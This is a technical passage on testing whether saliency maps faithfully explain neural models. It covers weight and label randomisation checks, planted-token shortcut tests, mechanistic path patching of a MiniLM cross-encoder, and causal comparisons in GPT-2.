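Deletion tests score damaged text, so a change in score may come from the loss of a word or from the strangeness of what remains. To avoid this, testers can leave the text intact and randomise the model's weights to see whether the saliency map changes, train a model to depend on a chosen word and check whether the map highlights it, or compare the map with mechanisms already identified by experiments inside the network.

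### Scrambling the weights or the labels

A saliency map that stays the same when the model changes cannot explain the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests of saliency methods on image classifiers, the first of which randomises the model's weights.

1. Compute saliency maps for the trained network.
2. Replace the last layer's weights with random numbers and compute the maps again.
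3. Work down through the network in the same way until every layer is random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new maps are to the originals.

In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images with randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The network trained on shuffled labels does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should look different.

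A method fails if its maps hardly change. An edge detector is the extreme case because it can draw a convincing outline of a bird without using a model. Maps from guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, also changed little when the weights were randomised. Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests and passed.

With IG and gradient × input, the bird in the input image stayed visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately when the signs were kept. Both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the outline of the picture appears in the map whatever the weights are. Comparing absolute values may therefore make a method fail the randomisation test even though its signs have changed completely.

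Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that many methods with altered backward rules, including common versions of LRP, produce explanations that do not depend on the later layers. DeepLIFT was the only exception among the methods they tested. A typical altered rule passes back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices maps every starting vector to the same direction.

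For example, suppose each layer passes 60% of a unit's relevance down to the same unit and 40% to its neighbour. An explanation of "cat" starts at $(1,0)$ and one of "dog" at $(0,1)$. After one layer they are $(0.6,0.4)$ and $(0.4,0.6)$. After three they are $(0.504,0.496)$ and $(0.496,0.504)$, so the two maps are almost identical. In a reranker, "true" and "false" would likewise get nearly the same map.

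The proof does not cover the repaired backward passes for transformers described earlier, because those keep negative values, but they could still fail the test. Sarpong and Commey list altered backward rules among the hidden choices that papers should report, because these rules commonly lead to this failure. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps more charitably, as showing what input information the decision used rather than how much each input counted. Under that interpretation, the values cannot be read as shares of a score.

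### Why a pass is not enough

Random noise gets a top score on the weight test, because two noisy maps don't resemble each other. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for the usual measure of image similarity. In BERT, for example, gradient × input at the summed embeddings is mostly rounding error, as shown earlier, so it would probably change completely with every new set of weights and pass the test.

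Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with occlusion on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than plain gradients, gradient × input and IG on the randomisation test, but clearly better when the researchers blurred the most highly attributed regions and measured the fall in the output. Both tests are imperfect, because randomising the weights produces an implausible model and blurring produces implausible pictures. Still, it would be rash to rank methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomised.

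A faithful map may also stay similar after layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, random layers above them can't either, so the grass should stay blank on the map. Skip connections can also limit the change. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34 image classifier, its logits still correlated strongly with the originals, because much of the signal bypassed that layer. BERT has a skip connection around every attention and feed-forward step. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes/no check for whether the weights affect the map at all, and object only to using the size of the change as a grade.

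The result of a randomisation test also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both correctly highlight it. They built tasks whose images also contain irrelevant objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determines the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave different maps for trained and random networks, and it highlighted the right object.

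They conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish the methods. They replaced or retrained whole networks, so even a map that depended only on the early layers could have changed. Their result therefore does not rule out that guided backpropagation ignores the last layers.

### From image classifiers to rerankers

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the weight test on a BERT classifier of film reviews. As soon as they randomised the top layer, the median similarity between the new and original IG maps fell to about zero, whether or not they multiplied by the input. On an image network, however, IG maps with the multiplier kept about twice as much structural similarity as maps without it.

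Their explanation is that an embedding has no visible outline to carry over, and that summing hundreds of dimensions per token cancels most of the multiplier's contribution. IG's partial failure on images therefore does not recur on this text model.

A saliency method that passes the randomisation test on image networks may still fail it on text models. Layer normalisation divides each token's embedding by its standard deviation, so a token whose embedding has half the standard deviation gets a gradient twice as large, other things being equal. Randomising the layers above does not change that factor. A map of gradient norms could therefore keep part of its pattern in a BERT model with random upper layers, even though plain gradients passed the test on image networks that have no layer normalisation at the input.

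None of these studies tested a reranker. To do so, one could take a few hundred query-document pairs, randomise the scoring layer and then each layer below it, and compare signed maps at every stage over several random draws. One would also need to record how far the scores changed, since a faithful map should change little if the scores hardly did. For the label test, one could train a reranker with a random candidate marked as relevant for each query. A map that stayed nearly the same in either test would be useless as an explanation of the ranking. A change would show only that the map depends on the weights, not that it highlights the right words.

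### Planting a word the model has to use

Checking whether a saliency map finds the right words requires knowing which words those are. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) made sure they knew by training text classifiers on rules they had designed. They added invented tokens to the vocabulary, inserted them at random positions in copies of real texts, and labelled each copy according to one of three rules. The copies enlarged the training data by 20%.

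- With a single token, the token alone determines the label.
- With a token in context, it does so only if another invented token is also present.
- With an ordered pair, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first.

They then checked that the model had learned the rule. BERT classifiers trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on texts labelled by the rule, while classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points. The invented tokens must therefore determine the output on the texts labelled by the rule, and a faithful saliency map should rank them first.

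The table shows the share of invented tokens that each method placed at the top of its ranking, averaged over two film-review datasets and one toxic-comment dataset. All results are for logits. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text in sequence.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
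| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| IG, zero vectors | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| IG, PAD | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| IG, MASK (BERT) or unknown word (LSTM) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. Methods that succeeded on a simple rule could also fail on a harder one. In the LSTM, gradient × input found all the important tokens when the rule depended on a single token, but only 60% when it depended on a token in context. Each figure comes from one training run per dataset, so small differences mean little, but large ones are hard to dismiss as chance.

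For BERT, IG from zero vectors scored exactly the same as gradient × input, with 100 steps or 1,000. Layer normalisation would explain this if Bastings and colleagues took the gradients at the summed embeddings. As shown earlier, shrinking these by a factor $\alpha$ leaves the output unchanged, so

$$\nabla_i S(\alpha e)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla_i S(e)$$

Every step of the path then ranks the tokens in the same order as the last step, and averaging more of them cannot help.

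The PAD result is more worrying for rerankers, because padding is their usual baseline. The PAD baseline found only a fifth of the ordered tokens in BERT. This is a good reason to compare PAD with MASK before trusting either, although it doesn't prove that padding works badly for a relevance score.

The gradient norm's near-perfect score also has limits. The test measures only whether a method finds the tokens, so it doesn't penalise the gradient norm for lacking signs that show which label each token supports. The invented tokens are also unusually decisive, and a word that only slightly raises the score of a good passage may be much harder to find.

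### A planted word for a reranker

The BM25 score that Askari and colleagues inserted into passages was similar to a planted feature, but nobody knew how much the reranker relied on the score. A stricter test needs a control document.

1. Choose a passage and make two copies that differ in one invented token, "#1" in the first and "#0" in the second. Label the first relevant and the second non-relevant. Vary the token's position from passage to passage.
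2. Add many such pairs to the normal training data and train the reranker.
3. Check on new pairs that the "#1" copy nearly always outranks its control, that a reranker trained without the pairs prefers it only half the time, and that nDCG@10 on ordinary queries has not fallen.
4. Compute the map of the margin between the two copies and see whether the invented token comes first.

Apart from the invented word, the copies have the same words in the same positions, so the tester can easily subtract one saliency map from the other. With IG, the tester should keep the baseline used in practice. If the tester used the control as the baseline, every word except the invented one would get a score of exactly zero, and the method could not fail the test.

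A harder version would make "#1" affect the score only when the query contains another invented token, "#q". This is closer to what a reranker does, since a document word can matter for one query and not for another. The control uses the same pair of copies but removes "#q" from the query. A faithful map should highlight "#1" when "#q" is present and give it almost no weight in the control. A map that highlights "#1" both times is detecting an unusual word rather than its effect on the ranking.

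### A ranker whose contributions are known

Another way to get a reference answer is to use a model that is transparent from the start. Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues, in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, used a neural ranker that computes a subscore for each feature with a separate small network and adds them up:

$$f(d)=f_1(d_1)+f_2(d_2)+\dots+f_M(d_M)$$

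The subscores are the true contributions. The ranker used 100 numeric features from a Yahoo dataset, not words. The researchers explained the documents it ranked second and tenth for 20 queries. They tested variants of LIME and KernelSHAP, but no gradient method.

The methods did poorly on a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1. They scored between 0.11 and 0.24, while random numbers scored between 0.19 and 0.22. On a second measure, which compares the sets of top features at every length, some of the researchers' own LIME variants beat random numbers by 20 to 30%. The researchers call these variants the most faithful overall, but the first measure hardly supports that.

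The way the researchers define a feature's true contribution may explain part of the failure. For a sum like this, exact Shapley values equal each subscore minus its average over the background data. A feature that adds 2 points to every document has a true contribution of 2 by the researchers' definition but a Shapley value of 0, which is arguably the better answer for a ranking because the feature doesn't change the order.

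IG would be exact on this ranker apart from numerical error, as it is for any score that is a plain sum. That would be little evidence that IG is faithful on cross-encoders, where query and document words interact.

### A semantic version of BM25 inside MiniLM

For a trained cross-encoder, intervening in the network gives the closest thing to a known answer. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) did this with the 12-layer MiniLM cross-encoder in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*. They used path patching, which starts from two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada" with and without an extra "Quebec" at the end.

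1. Run the reranker on both inputs and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on the original again, but give one attention head the output it had for the altered input. Freeze everything else except the component that is to receive the signal, and store what that component now computes.
3. Run the original once more with the stored value in place, and measure how much the score changes.

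A large change means that the first head sends information about the extra word directly to the receiver. Lu and colleagues worked backward from the score. They did the same with related words, such as an added "Toronto".

Lu and colleagues found 13 "matching heads" in layers 0 to 8, where query words attend to identical or similar words in the document. The total attention from a query word works as a soft term frequency, a count in which near-synonyms count partially. For most of these heads, the first occurrence of a word raised the attention sharply and later ones added little, as in BM25. Adding irrelevant sentences also changed the attention, so the heads carry information about length too. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 13 heads with their averages, the mean score of documents with an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4.

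Two heads in layers 8 and 9 then spread the information about rare query words to the rest of the query. Four heads in layer 10 pass it on to CLS. Three of these attend more to rarer query words, and the fourth attends mainly to common ones.

The embeddings encode word rarity. The strongest single component of the embedding table has a correlation of −0.71 with a word's rarity weight. When Lu and colleagues edited this component to make one query word look rarer, the score of a document that repeated that word rose. Making the word look more common lowered the score, though both trends partly reversed after very large edits.

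They fitted a linear formula to see how much of the score this mechanism explains. For each query word, the formula combines the rarity value, the attention of the 13 heads and the product of the two. On 278,194 pairs from 12 datasets, the formula's scores had a median correlation of 0.84 with the reranker's, compared with 0.46 for ordinary BM25.

A correlation of 0.84 is impressive for such a simple formula, but it accounts for only about 70% of the variance. The rest may well determine the order of documents with close scores. The formula also uses attention values from inside the reranker and needs a separate fit for each query length, so the fit alone would be weak evidence. The patching and the edits are stronger evidence.

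Lu and colleagues studied a single small model and did not examine its feed-forward layers. Vast and colleagues found similar matching in their cross-encoders, but they avoided path patching because it is hard to scale. They also suggest that MiniLM mainly detects signs of non-relevance, which is hard to reconcile with a score built up from matches.

### What a token map should then show

If this account is right, a saliency map of MiniLM's score should highlight document words that match the query, including near-synonyms, and give larger attributions to matches with rare query words. Words unrelated to the query should get small negative attributions, because they lengthen the document.

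The expected values still depend on the method. Suppose a reranker adds 3 points for the first mention of "shingles", 0.6 for the second, and 1 for a mention of "schedule". A document with two mentions of "shingles" and one of "schedule" scores 4.6. If IG holds the query fixed and starts the document from a baseline with no matches, it gives 1.8 to each "shingles" and 1 to "schedule". Deleting one word at a time gives 0.6 to each "shingles" and 1 to "schedule", so "schedule" now ranks higher. Both results agree with the mechanism, so a tester should work out what values the method should produce for that mechanism before calling a map wrong.

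The embedding edit allows a more direct test. The tester edits the embedding of "shingles" so that the model processes it as a slightly rarer word, confirms that the score rises, and computes the map again. The attributions of "shingles" and its matches should grow by about as much as the score. The text stays the same, and the tester knows which word caused the change.

The account also affects how to interpret a weight randomisation test. Randomising layers 9 to 11 leaves all 13 matching heads intact, and the query vectors still contain the matches. The randomised layers could also respond to those matches, so a map that still highlights matching words might be correct. Only randomising the lower layers as well would show whether it is.

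A token map could not have revealed this mechanism, however, because it cannot show that the matches pass through the query words on their way to CLS, or that rarity multiplies the match instead of adding to it. Ordinary BM25 would produce a similar map for a document with exact matches. Agreement with the mechanism is therefore evidence that a map is faithful, but the same map would also fit other mechanisms.

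### Size and direction in GPT-2

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attributions with interventions in GPT-2, a small language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A simple classifier (a probe) predicted the sentiment of film reviews from these features. SHAP, IG and gradient × input then attributed the probe's output to the features.

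For the causal comparison, the researchers strengthened each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. For SHAP and IG, the size of a feature's attribution had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of its effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed call the lower figure moderate, but it is weak for picking out the features that matter. Correlations for direction were worse, between −0.16 and −0.03, and none was statistically significant. With a neural probe, the three methods agreed with each other much better, at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

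Averaging signed attributions seems to have affected the result for direction by destroying information that the gradients contained. With a linear probe, a feature's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its mean activations in the test sentences and in the 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same dataset, so that difference is mostly chance. If the weight is 2 and the means are 0.48 and 0.50, the attribution is −0.04, although strengthening the feature raises the probe's output. The weights, which are the probe's gradients, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects. Attributions for single sentences did somewhat better on direction than the averages, but their correlations with the effects were only 0.09 to 0.14 among active features.

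A second problem is that the attributions explain the probe while the interventions measure GPT-2, and the probe may use features that GPT-2 does not. A reranker would allow a cleaner comparison, because the attributions can explain the same relevance score that the interventions change.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they removed the only sentiment word, the figure was 52%, barely better than chance. The same difficulty arises in search when a page ranks low because it never mentions a schedule, since a heat map can't highlight a word that isn't in the text.
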